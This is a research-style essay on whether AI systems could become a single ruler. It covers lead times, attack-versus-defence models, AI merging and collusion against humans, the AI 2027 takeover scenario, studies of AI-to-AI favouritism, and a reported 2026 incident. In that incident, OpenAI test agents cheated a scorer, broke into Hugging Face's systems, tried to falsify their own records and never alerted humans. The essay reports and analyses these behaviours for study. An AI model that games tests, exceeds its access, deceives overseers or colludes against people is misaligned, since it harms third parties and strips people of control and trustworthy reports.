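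Models that anyone can download have not been far behind either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In the steady column of the table, a gap like that would never grow beyond a factor of two.

Such gaps are short for ordinary commercial reasons. Employees change jobs and talk, and a company that knows a method works can copy it faster than the leader can discover the next one. Companies also rent out their best AIs, so a rival can use the leader's product to catch up. *Paths to singleton* argues that, at any given time, further research may cost the leader more than it earns, while companies behind it still profit from closing the gap.

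A leading company could escape some of these pressures by keeping its best model to itself and using it only for research. It would give up a lot of revenue, but it might gain a much larger lead than public rankings show, since they include only models that outsiders can use. If this research kept earning higher returns than any other investment, the company could pursue both profit and power. This is the best reply to the evidence of close competition, because the gap that matters is between unreleased models, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

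### Hanson's objection that progress is shared

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that a small project could go from insignificant to dominant before the rest of the world reacted. He pointed out that human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build cities.

He also compared self-improvement to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces on average slightly less than one further neutron, the reaction dies out. In 1942 Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006 further neutrons per neutron, and its output began doubling about every two minutes. A tiny change in the design was enough to turn almost no reaction into runaway growth. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues set out likewise has a threshold at 1.

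Hanson looked instead at earlier jumps in growth. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming economies doubled about every 1,000 years, and industrial ones about every 15 years. He thought AI could bring another such jump, perhaps to an economy that doubled within weeks. But the gains from farming and industry spread beyond their inventors. Britain industrialised first, other countries copied it, and within a century some had overtaken it.

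He reasoned that an innovation is rarely worth much alone because it depends on thousands of others, and no single group can produce them all. He expected that most of the power of intelligence would likewise come from a large stock of knowledge and skills instead of one brilliant design. A project that found a better design would still have to trade for the other knowledge and skills it needed.

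Later events have partly supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Building a leading AI has required huge amounts of data, chips and money, and several companies have reached similar results within months of each other, much as Hanson expected. But he also praised Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand. Today's models learn by applying a fairly simple method to a great deal of text, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that one general method could achieve a lot.

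Yudkowsky's best reply to the historical argument is that every economy in Hanson's series consisted of people with much the same brains, and none could copy its best engineer a million times overnight or redesign that engineer. Hanson can answer that a million copied engineers would still need chips from Taiwan and electricity from somebody's power station. But his history is only partly reassuring, because although Britain never ruled the world, its empire at its height covered about a quarter of the Earth's land.

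### Slow training and the limits of a quick victory

Millidge thinks the important comparison is between an AI's lead over its nearest rival and the time it takes to double its capability. To get far ahead, it would have to double many times before the rival caught up. In his early writing, Yudkowsky allowed for doublings within seconds or hours because he assumed AIs would think at the speed of their chips. Today's models are far slower, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A developer with a four-month lead could therefore complete only about one round of improvement before its rival reached the same point.

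Millidge also expects diminishing returns. Developers have to double the resources they put into training for each equal reduction in a model's errors. Expanding computing power and electricity supply takes months or years, even for someone who already has all the necessary ideas. He mentions Moore's law as an exception, because chips improved exponentially for decades even though, as far as he knows, spending on them did not always grow as fast.

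He leans only weakly against a very fast takeoff, since AIs might find ways around the delay. They could learn new skills as they work, as people do, without training a new model. They could also rewrite the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, which takes much less time to change.

An AI that got far ahead would still have to use its advantage quickly. Winning elections takes years, and so does becoming rich enough to buy up everyone else's chips. Millidge thinks the fastest route would be to sabotage rival laboratories by hacking their computers. The defenders would have AIs only slightly weaker than the attacker, and he thinks defence usually has the advantage. But he suspects that a true superintelligence would be very good at such attacks.

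### Could rivals hold back a leader?

An AI might come to rule gradually. If all AIs grow at the same percentage rate, the absolute gap between the largest and the others keeps widening. If larger ones grow faster, the leader's share of the total also rises. Human organisations eventually lose efficiency as they grow, because their members misunderstand each other and pursue their own careers. Millidge thinks a large group of AI copies might have these problems much less and so keep growing for longer.

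Millidge replies that the others would combine against the leader. Players of strategy games such as *Civilization* know that the largest empire will win if they leave it alone, so they attack it together. If power simply added up, an AI twice as powerful as each of its rivals would be weaker than any three of them combined, and one eight times as powerful would be weaker than nine. He sees a similar pattern in Europe from about the 17th century, when alliances repeatedly stopped the strongest state. He therefore expects a few large AI powers to balance each other, perhaps in two opposing blocs.

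Alliances against a leading power can fail, however. In the third century BC, six Chinese states had strong reasons to unite against Qin, and several times formed alliances against it. Qin broke up the alliances by making separate deals with some of the states, and conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC. A leading AI could also try to divide its rivals with separate deals, or hide how capable it was until it was too late for them to unite. Each rival would also be tempted to let the others do the fighting.

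A coalition of AI powers could at least communicate instantly, unlike ancient states. Its members might be AIs, or companies and governments that use them. If people had to approve every step, the coalition could be much slower than the AI it was trying to stop. The argument that a coalition would stop a leading AI is therefore strongest when the AI's lead is small and visible, and when it grows slowly enough for the others to respond.

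### One mind or a society?

Another objection is that the most capable AI might not be a single system. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work with Google, call the picture of one titanic mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect AI to develop as life did in its major evolutionary transitions, when simpler units began to live and work together.

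In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) think human-level general AI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes them as saying that such a network's intelligence lies in the rules, procedures and feedback of the framework that connects its agents. If so, a company with a slightly worse model could beat the company with the best one by dividing up the work better. Pulling far ahead would also be harder, because an improved model would still depend on tools, institutions and people elsewhere.

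This is a good reason to doubt that a model alone in a laboratory could outgrow the world, but a weaker reason to expect many independent powers, because a society of agents can have one owner or one goal. In one respect, the comparison with evolution even supports the idea of a single power. A human body works because its trillions of cells no longer compete as separate organisms. A society of AIs might similarly act as one power, either because a single company built it that way or because its members joined together.

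### Which conditions favour one power or several?

In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the contest to a comparison of times. They imagine that the first sufficiently powerful AI attacks its rival as soon as it can, and that the rival prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is the time between the start of one AI's rise and the start of the other's. The length of the rise doesn't matter if it is the same for both. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. With a lag of 15 days, the rival's defence is ready on day 18, before the attack, and both AIs survive. With a lag of 60 days, the attack comes long before the rival can defend itself.

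Scarce resources can change the result. If an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50 and the defender starts 51 days behind, the attacker wins by one day. If a shortage of computing power makes both preparations take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defender is ready after 126. This assumes that the shortage doesn't also delay the rival's rise, which it might if the leader has bought most of the chips.

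An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Let V be the value it places on victory, N the value of leaving its rival alone, and F the value of a failed attack. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success p is high enough:

p > (N − F) / (V − F)

If an AI values victory at 100, peace at 60 and failure at 50, a 20% chance of victory is enough to justify an attack. If failure would bring severe retaliation and is worth 0, the AI needs a 60% chance. More rivals would make it more cautious. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding against each of ten rivals, it has only a 35% chance of succeeding against all of them.

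The table sets out the conditions that matter most in their model.

| | Favours one power | Favours several |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leading AIs | Longer than an attack takes | Much shorter than an attack takes |
| Attack and defence | Attacks are quicker to prepare | Developers have already repaired most weaknesses |
| Rivals | One or two, with similar software | Many, with different weaknesses |
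| Knowledge of the race | The leader knows it is first | No AI is sure whether it is first |
| Failed attacks | Cost little | Bring retaliation or the loss of valuable trade |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a lag of months and an attack time of days would make a single ruler very likely, and in one example they put the chance at 92% or more. But an attack in their model has to disable the rival permanently. Shutting down a company's computers for a week would not be enough if the company kept a copy of its AI in a vault. Destroying every copy, and preventing people from training another AI, might take much longer than the lag. The model also leaves out bargaining and treats people as bystanders, although people own the computers on both sides.

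Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer several powerful AIs to a single ruler. If one AI in ten is friendly to people, a single ruler has a 10% chance of being friendly, while a population of a hundred would include about ten friendly AIs to take people's side. Yet they hesitate to recommend more AI projects to shorten the lag, because each new project makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build such AIs at all. Millidge points out that better security also has a drawback, because defences that stop a hostile AI from disabling its rivals would also stop a friendly one from disabling hostile rivals.

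## Could many AIs come to act as one ruler?

A community of AIs could become a single power even if no member got far ahead of the others. Copies of one model might share a goal and act together from the start. Separate AIs might merge by making an enforceable agreement to act from then on as one agent with a compromise goal. AIs that stay separate might form a coalition that shuts people out, but the coalition would count as an AI overlord only if it held together well enough to decide as one agent.

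Copies of a single AI would need the least new technology to act as one ruler, because companies already run thousands of them. To merge, different AIs would need a way to check each other's intentions, and none exists yet. A coalition would require AIs to trust one another more than they trust people, and experiments so far have produced little evidence that they do.

### Copies of one model

Developers have good reasons to run many copies of a capable AI and to let the copies share what they learn. The essay *AGIs as collectives* argues that it might then make sense to think of the group as one AI. Similarly, from a chimpanzee's point of view, humans took over the world because millions of them learned from one another, not because any one human was clever enough to do it alone.

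Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, gives an economic version of this argument. Many industries reward size, but large organisations are hard to coordinate. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, suggests that copies of one AI would coordinate so easily that they could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. The copies would not need a goal of their own if they all obeyed the same person, who would then be the ruler. If the business grew to cover the world, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but it would become an AI overlord only if the copies stopped obeying.

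Copies that start with the same goal may not keep it if they have separate memories. A copy that had managed a port for ten years might fight for the port's budget, as a human official would. The group could prevent this by regularly resetting its members to the original, but it would lose what they had learned. Hanson has pointed out that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Two such copies could work from different information and get in each other's way.

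### Why separate AIs might merge

*trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), a message to an online mailing list, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing everything the other side knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but create others, because managers and employees of a bigger firm have more room to pursue their own interests. Dai thought merging would suit AIs better, because they could create a third AI to serve them both, and it would have no career of its own to pursue.

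Dai returned to the idea in 2019, using the notion of a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. Two AIs could each replace their own utility function with a compromise and let the other check the change. Or they could build a successor with the compromise goal and hand their resources over to it. The simplest compromise is a weighted average:

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

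Dai concluded that sharing a legal system with AIs, as Hanson proposes, would probably not protect people, because merged AIs would have no disputes for a court to settle. Dai also concluded that an AI that lets people switch it off or change it would be a poor partner to merge with for one that doesn't, because the other AI's goal would then depend on what those people decided. If merging is a big advantage, AIs that people can control would lose out to those they can't.

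The weighted average is hard to agree on. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and a unit of metal makes ten paperclips or one staple. With equal weights, each unit adds 5 to the score if made into paperclips and 0.5 if made into a staple, so the merged AI makes only paperclips and B gets nothing. If they lower A's weight to 1/11, the two uses score the same, but then even a slight change in manufacturing costs would lead the merged AI to use all the metal for one product. AIs with goals like these would do better to agree on fixed shares of the metal, or to toss a coin for all of it.

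They might also disagree about the future. Critch, who wrote the production web story, has shown that agents with different beliefs would in effect bet their influence over the merged agent on their predictions. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks an event is 80% likely while B thinks it is 40% likely. If the event happens, their weights change to a ratio of 0.8 to 0.4, which gives A two-thirds of the influence. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.6, and B gets three-quarters. After many such bets, the merged agent could serve almost only the AI that predicted better, even though the two started as equals.

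### What two AIs could gain from a deal

Suppose A and B both want control of the same resources, whose total value is 1. A would win a conflict with probability 0.6, and the conflict would destroy 20% of what is at stake. If they fight, each can expect

A: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

B: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

These add up to 0.80, and the fighting destroys the rest. Any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is therefore better for both than fighting. If they divide the saving equally, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42. (This assumes that an AI values twice the resources exactly twice as much.)

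The political scientist James Fearon used similar reasoning in 1995 to ask why countries fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was that they may disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chances at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, then A wants at least 0.56 and B at least 0.48, which together come to more than there is. Where p_A and p_B are each side's estimate of its own chances and d is the share that conflict destroys, a deal is possible only if

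(p_A + p_B) × (1 − d) < 1

If a war would destroy 20% of what two sides are fighting over, both can prefer a settlement only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 1.25. AIs could perhaps agree on those chances more easily than governments do by running the same simulations. But each AI would still gain by seeming stronger than it was, so neither could simply trust what the other said about its own strength.

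Fearon's other relevant answer was that a settlement can change the balance of power. Suppose A uses its 0.58 to build up its forces until it would win with probability 0.8. An attack is now worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to A, so it has a reason to break the deal, and B would expect only 0.16. If B foresees this, it will fight at once, while it can still expect 0.32.

A and B could also fail to agree on a point within the range. If A commits to taking 0.66 and B commits to taking 0.50, each would have accepted the other's demand, but the two demands add up to 1.16. Couples who both want a clean kitchen can still argue about who washes up, and intelligence doesn't guarantee that AIs would avoid such disputes.

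### Making the deal last

For a deal to last, each AI must be able to check that the other is keeping it, and cheating must leave the cheater worse off. Computer programs may have one advantage over people, because they can read each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the consequences in 2004 and called the result a program equilibrium.

In Tennenholtz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player hands in a program that reads the other player's program before choosing whether to cooperate or attack. Suppose both hand in this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, attack." Both then cooperate. If mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual attack is worth 1, a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other program attacks, so neither player has a reason to switch.

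Requiring an exact match is fragile, since one extra space in the text would stop two programs from cooperating. In 2014, a group that included Christiano and Yudkowsky replaced the match with a proof. Their program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them differently.

Present AIs are much harder to inspect than these short programs, because nobody, human or AI, can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights and work out what it will do in every situation. An AI that handed over its weights for inspection would also let its rival copy it or search it for weaknesses. The rival would still have to check that the first AI was running those same weights on all its computers. Punishing an AI for breaking an agreement might also be harder than punishing a person, because the AI has no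 single body for the police to find and could keep a spare copy in another country.

In reply to the problem of opacity, Dai suggests that an AI might separate out the part of its network that contains its goals. Even if most AIs couldn't do this, those that could would be able to merge, and might outcompete the rest. This argument works only if merging brings a large advantage and having separable goals doesn't make an AI much less capable. We don't know whether either is true.

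A and B could avoid part of the difficulty by building a successor together, because they would need to understand only the new AI, not each other. But they would need a reliable method for giving it the goal they had agreed on. AI developers don't have such a method, which is why misalignment is a problem. AIs that also lacked one couldn't safely merge this way, so mergers are likely to come late if they come at all.

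### A coalition without humans

AIs could also work together without merging. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) describes a hopeful view from the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, in which a variety of AIs would recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks they would naturally end up cooperating with one another but not with people, because their agreements would depend on reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do reliably.

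In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples produces designs, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks them. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can work out that the designer has made this commitment, the two can cooperate without communicating. A human checker could not confirm the commitment, and the designer could not confirm a human's promise in return.

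*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned AIs might ally even if people tried to play them off against each other. The hope behind that strategy is that the AIs would have no loyalty to one another, so people could put them in situations where they would gain from betrayal. History offers some support for the essay's argument. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. But the agreement did not turn the Europeans into one power, and thirty years later most of them were at war with each other.

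An AI also has no clear reason to prefer another AI as its ally. Two AIs and humanity could pair up in three ways, and each AI may have more to fear from the other than from people. Suppose two AIs plan to seize control and share it equally, and the plan has a 10% chance of success. If failure leaves them with nothing, each can expect 5% of the total. People could win either one's loyalty by offering it anything it valued more than that. If the chance of success rose to 80%, they would have to offer something worth more than 40%.

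Yudkowsky would say that no AI could rely on such an offer. People can't show anyone their source code, but they can make promises believable in other ways, such as paying in advance, building a reputation for honesty and letting courts enforce contracts. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs would help here. The offer is most likely to work early, while people still control most of the computers and electricity an AI might want.

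### How *AI 2027* combines the three routes

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, all three routes lead to a single ruler.

In a fictional scenario, an American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Employees say "Agent-4" when they mean the whole group. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, since it happens to them all the time, but the group tries to preserve itself and gain influence, as human organisations do. It hides its aims from its overseers and designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

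Agent-5 then forms a coalition with DeepCent-2, a Chinese company's AI that is a few months behind and has somewhat different goals. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other's interests against people. Each AI then encourages its own government to arm against the other.

In the scenario, the United States and China make peace in 2029 and agree to replace their two AIs with a joint successor called Consensus-1, which they believe will want both countries to flourish. Its real goal, however, is a compromise between the two AIs' goals. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone because people are in the way of its factories.

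In the scenario, each side could also hold the other to the agreement because both replace their old AIs gradually, under inspection. If one side cheats when the work is 30% complete, the new AI already runs 30% of its infrastructure. If each side started with 100 units, the cheater would have 70 against 130 for the other side and the new AI combined. Cheating therefore gets less attractive as the replacement goes on, and the risk is greatest at the start, when the sides are still evenly matched. Either side could keep a secret data centre, but would have to hide it from an AI that ran nearly everything else.

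Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that designing such a successor is impossible today but would be easy once someone solved alignment for superintelligent AIs. In their story, Agent-4 solves it within a few months by working out how its own mind works. Without that solution, the two AIs could still conspire, but they couldn't safely replace themselves with a single ruler.

The story also has only two AI powers to reconcile. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts with three American companies only a month apart. More parties make a deal harder, since two AIs have one relationship to settle and five have ten. According to one comment on the 2026 scenario, its Consensus-1 would limit one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and distribute the rest through human institutions such as companies and markets. A merged ruler could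 leave people a substantial share if the bargain included their interests.

### Why collusion might fail

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can stop AIs from colluding by choosing how to arrange them. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adapts an argument from his 2019 report on AI services. The table lists his conditions.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
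|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Any AI can contact any other | Only through a few narrow channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Every AI knows the whole arrangement | Each AI knows only what its task requires |

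Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. Several different AIs competing to propose plans will produce better ones, and independent critics will catch more mistakes. One honest critic could be enough to expose a deception.

Having many AIs would give less protection against a secret plan than it seems to, because copies of one model do not decide independently. Suppose one AI in 100,000 would report the plan to people. If 300,000 AIs decided independently, the chance that none of them reported it would be only about 5%. Copies faced with the same evidence would probably all report the plan or all keep quiet, so a few AIs from different developers might be safer than a huge number of copies.

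Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. His argument is mainly about AIs that answer questions and propose plans, and it applies less well to agents that remember past dealings and act in the world for months. *AI 2027* puts its copies of Agent-5, which share a history, a goal and a memory, in nearly the worst position on his list. Commercial pressure could push real companies toward similar arrangements, because agents that share information freely get more done. Keeping agents apart is also hard, as the OpenAI agents of July 2026 showed.

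Yudkowsky concedes that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but he asks how those AIs could protect anyone from the stronger ones that somebody would build six months later. Drexler answers that the weaker AIs could design defences and test them in simulated attacks, and that people could build those defences first, while they still controlled most of the world's resources. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about how much people could achieve before AIs became able to collude than about whether collusion is possible.

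### Do models favour one another?

AIs might shut people out without any agreement if they simply preferred to deal with other AIs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for such a preference using product advertisements, scientific abstracts and film plot summaries. For each item, a language model chose between a description by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

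The results for scientific papers are less clear. In the 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, the research assistants who served as human judges also chose GPT-4's abstracts more than half the time, so GPT-4 may have written better abstracts. The evidence for bias comes mainly from the products, where people and models had opposite preferences.

Models can prefer AI-written text without favouring their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether models especially liked their own writing. Five models had each judged descriptions by all five. For products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and another model's text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the extra preference for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. The experiment would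 probably have detected an extra preference of five points, but it could have missed one of two or three.

Żatuchin also cites two studies of ten models that found no consistent ability to recognise their own writing. To conspire through their ordinary work, copies would need some way to recognise each other, so this is mildly reassuring. The models in the reanalysis are several generations old, though, and newer ones may be better at it.

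In a study of hiring, by contrast, models preferred résumés they had generated themselves to those written by people or by other models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). The bias against human writing was especially large, at 68% to 88% depending on the model. The two studies differ on whether models favour themselves over other models, but human writers did badly in both.

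In other experiments, the models are told who they are dealing with. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a mistaken majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members. This rose to 17.4% when they learned that the majority were other AIs rather than humans. A majority from the model's own family had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In a 1990 experiment on people, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to their own group.

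Researchers also ask agents to divide points between groups. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) told a group of 64 agents that everyone in the other group was human. Any gain for one group was a loss for the other. The paper reports a bias that depends on what the agents believe about the people they are dealing with.

Such tasks can exaggerate favouritism, because agents lose nothing by showing it. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) had eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divide points over ten rounds, and attributes most of the apparent favouritism to this. When agents had seen their own group treat everyone equally, the favouritism almost disappeared in all fifteen models tested. Eleven of the models chose a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group. Yet agents did not leave on their own to join a richer group, even when moving was free, so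 groups may be somewhat stable once they form.

Models' stated trust is also a poor guide to their behavior. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, then showed them examples of how well each had performed. The two methods revealed different biases.

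None of these experiments gave AIs a chance to form a lasting alliance that required sacrifices from them, so they provide little evidence about the coalition Yudkowsky fears. They are better evidence that people could face a commercial disadvantage even without any alliance among AIs. People could avoid much of it by having a model write their advertisements and résumés. Laurito and colleagues compare the price of doing so to a tax on taking part in the market, and warn that it would be worse if only AI agents had access to the best models.

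## Did a leader emerge when AI agents organised themselves in 2026?

Some agents became coordinators, but none became a ruler. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another in July 2026 and divided up work, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most prominent coordinator issued about a tenth of the assignments and could not enforce them. In a Google DeepMind experiment published that September, cheating spread among 100 agents without an organiser, and about a quarter of the agents objected. Both groups were trying to get credit on tests that people had set, so neither had the separate agenda that Schmidhuber predicts.

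### How the OpenAI agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't let anyone reach the code. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

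Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. They found that many agents, most of them with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat and so noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had decided its task was impossible left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, there were more than 70,000 messages and files.

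The group would probably have formed without this founder. Other agents had opened a smaller message board about five hours earlier. Agents had also left each other messages in the same store in June, but OpenAI erased them on 6 July while dealing with a security problem. The new agents started leaving messages again within a day of being switched on. OpenAI says agents were already using such boards during training in May, so the model may have learned the habit then.

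### Who gave the orders

About ten hours after the founder's first message, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined the board. The founder sent it a file of notes and suggested that it take over the research. The second agent became the main coordinator of the group's efforts to fool the program that would score them. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and about 10% over the periods when it was active.

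If 1,200 agents had assigned work equally, each would have issued less than 0.1% of the assignments. This agent issued about 10%, more than a hundred times an equal share, but most assignments still came from others.

Its reach was wider than its share of the orders. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. With so small a sample, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 15% to just under half. The figure also sounds more like command than it is. If each assignment an agent receives has a 10% chance of coming from one coordinator, the chance of getting at least one of them in k assignments is

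1 − 0.9ᵏ

An agent that took three jobs from various others would have a 27% chance of working for this coordinator at least once, and an agent that took four would have a 34% chance. Both figures are close to the share of agents in the sample that did.

The attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of the influence held by the main coordinator of the group's earlier work better than the percentages do. It was the group's largest project, and other agents came to lead it while the main coordinator was still running. The founder had asked whether anyone had login details for the site. Another agent found some, and on 11 July it also found a way to read private data. Hundreds of agents then dropped what they were doing to join in. A third agent, which got deeper into the company's systems that afternoon, became one of the attack's leading coordinators. The main coordinator sent some assignments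 too, hoping that Hugging Face hosted part of the test, but seems to have lost interest when nobody found any sign of this.

Much of the order came from customs that no single agent imposed. Agents claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off, and vetoed each other's plans. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. Personal mailboxes also became a custom. The first agent to create one never received a message in it, but another agent had the same idea five hours later, and others copied it.

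These customs often failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that someone had overwritten shared work despite its request to wait, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents began to sign messages cryptographically to prove who had written them, and 19 agents signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

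At about 01:30 on 12 July, most of the agents taking part in the attack stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the group shut them down. All eleven agents that they identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning, and activity fell sharply. The group lost a large part of its membership at the same time, so the drop doesn't show that it depended on its leaders. By 13 July, the agent that introduced the signatures was active as a new coordinator.

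### What the agents risked for one another

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of any agent that tried them. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One volunteer announced that it would try something that might permanently crash its system, and it never posted again. After about ten minutes, the others began warning everyone not to repeat the attempt.

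Recruiters could be insistent. When one agent tried to postpone a promised experiment by two hours, another told it that its own score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. The experiment seems to have gone ahead, although the investigators could not confirm this. The investigators also looked for agents that took help without giving any, and didn't notice any.

This is more than the laboratory experiments on favouritism could show, because these agents had something to lose, though many believed it was very little. They had worked out the correct codes by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One agent with a very large budget left at first objected to ending its run for the group, then reasoned that its own prospects might be close to nothing anyway. By contrast, an agent that still had a good chance of passing had invented one of the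 riskier experiments but removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because the danger to its score outweighed what the group might learn.

OpenAI's training may also explain some of the cooperation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that directs others, played an important role in making them defer to one another. An agent trained this way might treat a stranger's message as an instruction. Anderson adds that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission across test runs, so the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's agents. But Anthropic probably uses similar training, so training could still be the cause.

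### What the OpenAI agents wanted

The agents wanted to pass, and within hours of the first message the group had found a way to work out the correct code for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

About 700 agents broke into another company's systems to get around a check that they wrongly believed OpenAI had included. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes.

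The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
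| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents joined even partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, which is further evidence against a ruler. Only about a fifth mentioned helping the group. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or login details fit the theory of instrumental goals. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

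The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The investigators describe one agent that refused outright because it considered the activity malicious. Another carried on but declined to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a second vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first complied.

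No agent alerted a human. A search of the records found three to six agents that considered it, all of which dropped the idea. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it, though none looked for one. The agents made little effort to hide from people. They tried hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain small successful tests of this, but the reasoning the investigators saw was about deceiving the scorer.

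### What the investigation leaves open

Wijk and colleagues had three people and six days to get through more than a thousand very long records, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the others ran on an experimental one. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have made the agents' coordination sound more impressive, and their deception more innocent, than they really were. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

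OpenAI set the dates, agreed the list of questions with the investigators, and could remove information that was not public. The investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The investigators could not run the experimental model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack, so nobody outside the company can test whether the same agents would have followed a coordinator with a different goal, or stopped if it had told them to.

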